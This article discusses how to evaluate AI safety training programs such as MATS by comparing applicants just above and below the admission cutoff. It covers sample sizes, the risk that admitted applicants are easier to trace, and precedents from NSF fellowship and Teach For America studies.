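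Cutoffs don't always work as she describes. A commenter who has rated applicants for ML4Good explained that a program may admit everyone who meets a fixed standard, however many that is. He still expected little difference between the lowest-rated applicant admitted and the highest-rated one rejected, and the design depends on that similarity.

### The debate over the proposal

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program's main goal is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, and that it doesn't aim for every placement to be one that wouldn't have happened without it. Thomas-Walters answered that this could make the comparison easier, since researchers can also observe the time until someone's first safety job. A program might get people into the field a year sooner without changing how many enter within three years.

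Another commenter wanted MATS to go further and randomize admission among its best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that AI may match human abilities within only a few years, so a slightly worse cohort could be a serious loss. He added that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows and want only the best, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Thomas-Walters replied that the urgency is a reason to prefer her design, which uses past rounds and doesn't require mentors to take anyone they didn't choose.

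This answers the objection to randomizing, but mentor choice still complicates a threshold study. If each mentor picks fellows by their own criteria, no single score decides who gets into MATS. If the mentors ranked their applicants, staff could instead compare the lowest-ranked applicant each mentor accepted with the highest-ranked one they rejected.

Small samples are a more serious obstacle. A commenter from the Centre for Effective Altruism warned that a study of 100 people might miss a worthwhile effect, and that readers would then conclude the program doesn't work. Thomas-Walters agreed, and recommends pooling programs, although the results then can't be used to judge any one of them. A simple comparison needs about 90 observed people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of people in the field. Detecting a rise to 60% takes about 385 in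 each group, and estimating a jump at a cutoff takes more. By comparison, Mo and Conn (2017), in *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?*, surveyed over 32,000 applicants to Teach For America, which places graduates in schools in poor areas.

Several people also doubted that applicants near the cutoff are the right people to study. The commenter who had worked with ML4Good said a bootcamp of 15 is mostly run for its best three participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A threshold study would leave those three out because it compares only applicants near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are the most likely to find a safety job without help, so the program may make the most difference to people near the cutoff. She accepts that her method would help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but would be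 less useful for deciding whether the program should exist.

Her reply is convincing about who enters the field, but less so about what they do there. A brilliant researcher who would have joined anyway might still start an organization because of someone he met on the program. Neither side had data on this.

The comparison could also exaggerate a program's effect on the field. Suppose a safety team has one opening and would hire whichever of two applicants got into the fellowship. The study would record one person in the field above the cutoff and none below it, though the field gained nobody. Thomas-Walters notes that a placement adds to the field only if nobody equally good would have filled the job, and that finding this out requires asking employers.

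### Whether admission makes people easier to find

Looking people up avoids the problem of rejected applicants not replying, but admission itself may make a person easier to trace. A fellow gets a place on the program's website, a line on LinkedIn and often a published project. Suppose each group has 100 people, 50 of whom work in the field, and a search finds 45 of the 50 admitted applicants but only 35 of the 50 near-misses. If staff count everyone else as outside the field, the program appears to have an effect of 10 percentage points. Counting publications can also mislead, because a paper written during the fellowship shows only that the person attended it.

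Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino (2021), in *Training across the academy*, traced NSF fellows and honorable mentions in this way. They matched people on traits such as sex, university department and year, then searched for dissertations, first jobs and publications. Of 5,340 people, they found dissertation records for 76% and publications for 75%. They report finding first jobs for 92.9%, but their count of 4,273 is 80% of the sample. Winning the fellowship raised the chance of finishing a PhD by 2.5 percentage points and of getting an academic research job by 4.3 points. Effects this small could arise because winners were slightly easier to find.

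NSF publishes the names of honorable mentions, and Graddy-Reed and colleagues note that this may help their careers, which would make the fellowship's effect look smaller. An AI safety program's near-misses get no such boost. The study also removed people who got an honorable mention one year and won the fellowship later, who were probably among the most persistent near-misses. If rejected applicants get in on a second try, a safety program should keep them in the rejected group and report how many there were.

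NORC later tested software that gathers the same kind of data automatically. According to NORC's *Graduate Research Fellowship Program Pilot Project*, the results were very similar to those from searching by hand, though both methods have the same coverage gap.

A program can check for this problem by comparing the share of people it found on each side of the admission cutoff. In *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, Dobbie and Fryer (2015) surveyed Teach For America applicants and found that taking part made people more likely to work in education. They worried that alumni would be more willing to respond than rejected applicants, so they tested whether the response rate changed at the cutoff. They also checked whether unusually many applicants had scored just above the cutoff, which would suggest that interviewers had raised the scores of applicants they favored, and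 found no sign of this.

For a safety program, the best starting point is the LinkedIn address on each application form, which staff have for both groups. One person could record everyone's current job title and employer, and a second could decide which jobs count without knowing who was admitted. If the first person finds 90% of admitted applicants and 88% of near-misses, the Lee bounds are only about 2 points apart. If the rates are 90% and 60%, the bounds are 50 points apart, and the program would do better to spend its time looking for the near-misses it hasn't found.
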